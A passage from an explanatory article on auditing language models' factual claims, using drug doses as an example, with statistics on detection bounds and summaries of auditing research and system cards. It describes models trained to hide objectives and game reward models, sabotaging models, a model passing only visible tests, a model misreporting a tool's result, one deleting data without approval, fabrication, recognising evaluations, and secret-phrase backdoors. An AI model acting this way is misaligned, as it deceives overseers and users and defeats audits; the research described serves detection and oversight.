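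Traditional safety cases also assume that engineers designed the system to a specification and that the same input gives the same output. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and often have no settled ground truth to test against. Drug doses are easier to check than most topics because auditors can consult labels approved by regulators. A company may also build its product on a model that another company updates without notice, so an audit of one version may not apply to the next.

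Anthropic already uses this form of argument for the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines its developer's work. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes the case in numbered claims, each with its own supporting evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of a related report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in some places.

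### An argument about drug doses

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that answers nurses' questions, and the developer claims, "This model holds no dangerous false dosage claims." An argument for that claim would need at least seven steps.

| Step | Evidence | Can internal methods support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" means far enough from the approved dose to cause serious harm | Judgment of doctors and pharmacists | No |
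| The list of drugs, conditions and patient groups covers what nurses will ask | Drug formularies and records of use | No |
| The model's answer to each question agrees with the approved dose | Answers compared with current labels | No |
| The model stores no rival dose that another wording would bring out | Many wordings, probabilities of rival doses, patching | Partly |
| Where the model declines to answer, it stores no dangerous dose | Plain text for the model to complete, suppression of refusal features | Partly |
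| The test catches a known share of dangerous claims | Trials on models with planted false doses | No, and internal methods need this step too |
| The released system is the one the auditor tested | Records of versions, prompts and search tools | No |

The most important check is comparing the model's answers with drug labels, which anyone who can query the model can do. Access to the weights helps the auditor examine rival doses and refusals. For example, if the model assigns a 6% probability to a dose ten times too high, the auditor can see this in the output probabilities without using a lens or probe, or knowing which layer holds the claim.

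More testing can't prove the developer's claim that there are no dangerous doses. If the list contains only one dangerous claim, a test that catches 70% of dangerous claims has a 30% chance of missing it, even if the auditor tests every claim on the list. The developer can more realistically claim that less than a certain share of the doses are dangerous.

### What 300 clean results establish

Suppose a share $p$ of the model's dosage claims is dangerous and the test catches each dangerous claim with probability $s$. If the auditor draws one claim at random, the chance of catching a dangerous one is $sp$. The chance of catching none in $n$ independent draws is

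$$P(\text{none}) = (1 - sp)^n$$

The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the share at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{s}$$

For 300 claims, $0.05^{1/300}$ is 0.99006, so the numerator is 0.00994. Dividing by a detection rate of 0.7 gives 0.0142, or about 1.4%. If more than 1.4% of the claims were dangerous, fewer than 5% of such audits would find nothing. This is a weaker claim than a 95% probability that the share is below 1.4%, which would also depend on what the auditor had reason to expect beforehand.

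A bound of 1.4% may sound low. But if the list contains 10,000 dosage claims, the result is compatible with about 140 dangerous ones.

| Detection rate | Upper bound after 300 clean results |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 99% |
| Unknown | None |

If the detection rate is unknown, the audit gives no bound, because its results constrain only the product of $s$ and $p$. The same results could come from a good test of a nearly clean model or a useless test of a bad one. If every dosage claim in the model were dangerous but the test caught only 0.9% of them, an audit of 300 claims would still flag none about 7% of the time.

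Developers can estimate the detection rate by planting false doses and counting how many the test catches. If it catches 14 of 20, the estimate is 70%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be as low as 49%. Using 49% raises the bound to 2.0%. The overall confidence is then at least 90% rather than 95%, because either estimate could be wrong.

A test with a good average detection rate can still miss every claim of a particular kind. Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probes, for example, missed every planted claim about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and false doses for recently approved drugs might be missed too. A detection rate measured on older drugs wouldn't apply to these newer ones. Detection rates may also be lower for real subjects than for invented ones, since cross-model patching was less successful on real subjects.

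The formula also assumes that the test's misses are independent. Suppose "70%" instead means that the test works perfectly on 70% of models and not at all on the others. The chance of 300 clean results is then at least 30%, even if every claim is dangerous, so no sample size gives a 95% bound. This could happen if fine-tuning changed a model's activations so much that a probe stopped working on it.

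### Samples that don't represent the model

The calculation requires a random sample of all the claims the developer wants to make a promise about. Nobody can list every claim a model's weights hold, so the auditor samples from a list of questions, and the bound applies only to that list. If the list covers 80% of the model's dosage claims, the auditor knows nothing about the other 20%, all of which could be dangerous. The bound for all the model's dosage claims is therefore 0.8 × 1.4% + 20%, or about 21%.

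A sample of only well-known drugs can be worse than a small sample, because it leaves out the claims most likely to be wrong. If all the dangerous doses are for newborns and the auditor samples only adult doses, the audit will miss them no matter how many claims it checks.

Corrections can bias a sample that was originally random. Suppose the auditor finds one dangerous dose among the 300 claims, which raises the bound to about 2.2%. If the developer fixes that dose and the auditor retests the same 300 claims, a clean result doesn't bring the bound back to 1.4%, because the developer repaired a claim that was chosen for being in the sample. The auditor needs to draw 300 new claims at random.

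A test that wrongly flags 5% of true claims would flag about 15 of 300 even if the model had every claim right, and someone would have to check each flagged claim against the drug label. "None flagged" would then have to mean that no flagged claim was confirmed to be wrong, and the detection rate would have to include the checker's mistakes.

### The blind exercise of March 2025

To measure how often auditors detect a model's flaws, researchers need auditors who don't know what is wrong with the model and colleagues who do. Anthropic set up such an exercise in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One group wrote descriptions of 52 invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate.

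The group trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that described the 52 flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The group also trained it to conceal this aim. The exercise was about a hidden objective, but it has something in common with a factual audit because the fault began with planted false claims.

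Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of the odd behavior and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviors with the same cause. The three teams that had a representative sample of the training data succeeded, and the team without it failed.

One researcher on the best-performing team found the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features of a sparse autoencoder. One feature activated on training documents about flaws in reward models. This looked like evidence that the features had exposed information the model withheld.

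Anthropic then tried an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. With the same sentence about concerning behaviors as the query, the search found the documents equally well, so the team's success didn't depend on reading the model's internals.

The features were more useful than searching the training data when the auditor started from the behavior. For example, when the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the training data for that recipe returned only other recipes. The features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for flaws in reward models. Turning these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. An auditor investigating a strange dose might also see the error without knowing what to search for.

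Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real fault may not come from a small, identifiable set of documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to automated auditing agents. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the cause more often than agents with the baseline tools, and could find it without the training data. Internal methods may therefore partly make up for a lack of access to training data, but this experiment did not repeat the test with human teams.

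### A benchmark for auditing tools

People can't take part in the same blind exercise twice, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced them with an automated investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it doesn't disclose when asked. For example, one version flatters every user, and another favors Russia's interests in policy discussions.

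In *AuditBench*, researchers planted each behavior through either synthetic documents or example conversations, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The investigator's success depended heavily on this training. Across tools, it identified an average of 51.3% of behaviors in the easiest group, which had learned from documents, but only 22.2% in the hardest, which had learned from conversations. In the hardest group, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with its default equipment, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

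A detection rate measured on models trained with synthetic documents could therefore be much higher than the rate for a model trained differently. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their groups of models best resembles future models, so they recommend testing audit tools on many kinds of model.

The investigator did best with behavioral tools, particularly those that use other models to generate a wide range of prompts. Internal tools helped in some cases. In 16 runs on a model trained with documents, the default investigator only once identified skepticism about AI regulation that appeared when users discussed specific laws, and not otherwise. It succeeded eight times with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two behavioral tools.

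Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation helped the investigator find this, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

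Good evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the visible tests. Its active features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. An audit's detection rate can't be inferred from a tool's accuracy alone, because it also depends on whoever interprets the output.

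None of the 14 behaviors is a specific false claim about the world, such as a wrong dose. The closest is inventing citations when users ask for sources on AI safety, which is a general tendency rather than a particular stored claim. Researchers can't use the benchmark's success rates as $s$ in the dosage calculation, but they could build a version with planted wrong doses.

### The error rate of a behavioral audit

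Anthropic also tested the behavioral audit it runs before releasing models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who plays a similar role in real audits had two hours to review the results.

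The researcher classified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but averaging them with thousands of others hid the evidence. A factual audit has the same weakness if it reports one accuracy score, since one answer that gives a dangerous dose will hardly change the average.

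Catching all three saboteurs is encouraging, but three cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. An auditor with a true detection rate of only 37% would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The false alarm rate is even less certain, because an auditor that wrongly flagged 78% of benign models would still clear both of the benign models tested about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues caution that more subtle sabotage would be harder to find.

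### The Russian replies in Claude Opus 4.6

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes how researchers used sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles to investigate odd behavior that other tests had found.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example, a distressed person wrote in English about drinking vodka at night while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. At the word "next", before the prompt mentioned vodka, an oracle already described the text as Russian and a feature for Russia became active, so the mention of vodka can't explain these early signs. Researchers found the same early signs in transcripts where the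 model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish.

The card's account ends there, but in May Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described how they had investigated the case with natural language autoencoders. The model still replied in Russian after they changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed fixated on the user's supposed native language, so they suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found training data that matched this description.

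This case shows how reading activations can narrow a search. Searching the training data for Russian text would probably have returned a lot of harmless material, while the readings suggested a particular kind of faulty pair to look for. Confirming the suspicion still required access to the data. Finding such pairs also doesn't prove that they caused the replies. Proving that would require another training run without them.

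### Two more cases from the same card

Another investigation in the card comes closer to an audit of stored claims. In 2024, researchers published an experiment in which they told a model to play down animal welfare for the benefit of a fictional company, Jones Foods. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally recited these instructions when a prompt had a similar format, even though it hadn't been given them. The final version didn't do so on the prompt that Anthropic retested.

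Opus 4.6 no longer showed the problem in its answers. When researchers applied an activation oracle to one of its harmless answers, however, the oracle's output described the model as "told to operate as a Jones Food Company assistant". Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model still associates the prompt with the fictional scenario. The evidence is suggestive, but the association could have come from the oracle's own weights, because Anthropic had built the oracle from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6.

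Researchers also rigged a tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, so that its output conflicted with the model's own calculation. The model's arithmetic was correct, but its response falsely gave 491 as the tool's result.

Behavioral testing had revealed the model's false statement, and internal analysis helped explain it. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers checked whether the model had planned to mislead the user. An attribution graph showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this result influenced the answer more than the tool's output did. The deception features became active only after the model had written the wrong report.

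### Facts and internals in the Claude Opus 5 card

Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows that the two kinds of testing remain separate. Anthropic measured factual accuracy with AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that the model answers without looking anything up. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero.

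Opus 5 scored 0.49. Its accuracy was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its rate of wrong answers was also 6% higher. Both can rise if a model declines to answer less often. For the dosage claim, another drawback of this score is that a wrong answer counts the same whether or not it could hurt someone.

Anthropic also had an automated investigator use a natural language autoencoder to search the model's internals for thoughts it hadn't expressed, mostly in conversations that monitoring systems had already flagged. One recurring finding was "fabrication awareness", in which the model invented facts while its activations seemed to represent them as invented. In another, the model deleted data as though the user had approved it, when the conversation contained no approval.

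An auditor could use signs of fabrication to choose which answers to check, though an answer with a wrong dose that the model learned from consistent documents would probably show none. The findings also came from selected conversations and an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, so they don't give a rate for the released model.

Neither card's internal case studies audit factual claims as such, which would mean listing claims, finding what the model stores about each one and comparing that with an outside reference. The Opus 4.6 card's internal investigations cover particular episodes of strange behavior, and a separate chapter covers honesty on factual questions and false premises.

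### How much weight to give internal evidence

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that researchers would be able to examine a model with something like a brain scan that reveals most of its problems, and gave 2027 as Anthropic's target. He expected such scans to become an important part of how developers test their most capable models before release. If a developer trains a model until it behaves well in tests, good behavior in those tests becomes weaker evidence, and a scan could provide a separate check.

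Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more cautious in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published the following month. He doubted that any current approach, internal or behavioral, would give high confidence that a model isn't deceptive. Interpretability tools make errors, and failing to find something in a model doesn't show that it isn't there. He still considered the tools worth using as one layer of defense among several.

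The results in *AuditBench* favor the simpler position that developers should focus on behavioral tests. These tests were more effective on average, and they measure what users will experience. The case is particularly strong for false doses, since only the system's output can harm a nurse.

The best objection is that models may behave differently when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Opus 5 before release, found that the model could distinguish the institute's evaluations from real use when asked to, and cautioned that good results might not carry over to deployment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 recognized some tests, including one of factual honesty, without saying so. But recognizing a test matters less if the model isn't concealing anything, because an ordinary error, such as an incorrect drug dose, should appear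 in testing as well as in real use. Concealment would become a serious concern if an attacker had trained the model to give an incorrect dose only after a secret phrase.

### What internals add to asking the question again

The most obvious alternative to an internal audit for checking facts is consistency testing, which checks whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. If the model gives the same wrong drug dose every time, consistency testing will miss the error, which can be found by comparing the answer with the drug label.

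Internal methods are therefore worth adding only if they catch false claims that paraphrased questions and drug labels miss. Suppose these two checks together catch 80 of 100 planted false doses, while an internal method catches 70. If the misses are independent, the internal method will catch 14 of the 20 doses that the two checks missed, for a total of 94. If it catches only doses that they also catch, the total stays at 80. An auditor can't determine which is the case from the internal method's 70% score alone.

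Even 94% would lower the bound only modestly, from 1.24% to 1.06% after 300 clean results. The auditor could get the same improvement by testing about 53 more claims with the behavioral method alone, which would probably be cheaper.

An internal method would add something new if it caught even a few claims that behavioral tests can never reach, such as a dose that appears only after a secret phrase. To justify an internal audit, researchers should plant such claims in a model and report how many the method finds. After a test has found an error, internal methods can also help the developer decide whether to correct a stored dose, the model's recognition of a drug's name or a faulty batch of training data.

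### What reports and laws ask for

A reader can check an assurance argument only if the auditor reports the details. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine kinds of information, from 0 for none to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation but 0.35 for the auditors' access and resources. The lowest average was 0.15, for integrity, which covers how the developer chose and paid the auditors.

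These omissions would be serious in an internal audit. A reader would need to know whether the auditor had the weights, the training data and the final version of the model. For the dosage example, the report should also state how the auditor drew the 300 claims and measured the detection rate, because the bound depends on both. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 21 governance frameworks they examined give little guidance on such reporting.

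The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and focuses on systemic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. Developers who sign it agree to evaluate these risks, report on them to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, involve independent outside evaluators.

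California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. Anthropic describes its procedures for both regimes in a single compliance framework.

Neither the code nor the California law requires developers to audit a model's stored factual claims or to report the detection rate of such an audit. Both focus on large-scale risks, which would usually exclude a wrong dose that harms patients one at a time. If a company sold the model specifically to recommend doses, medical device rules would probably matter more.
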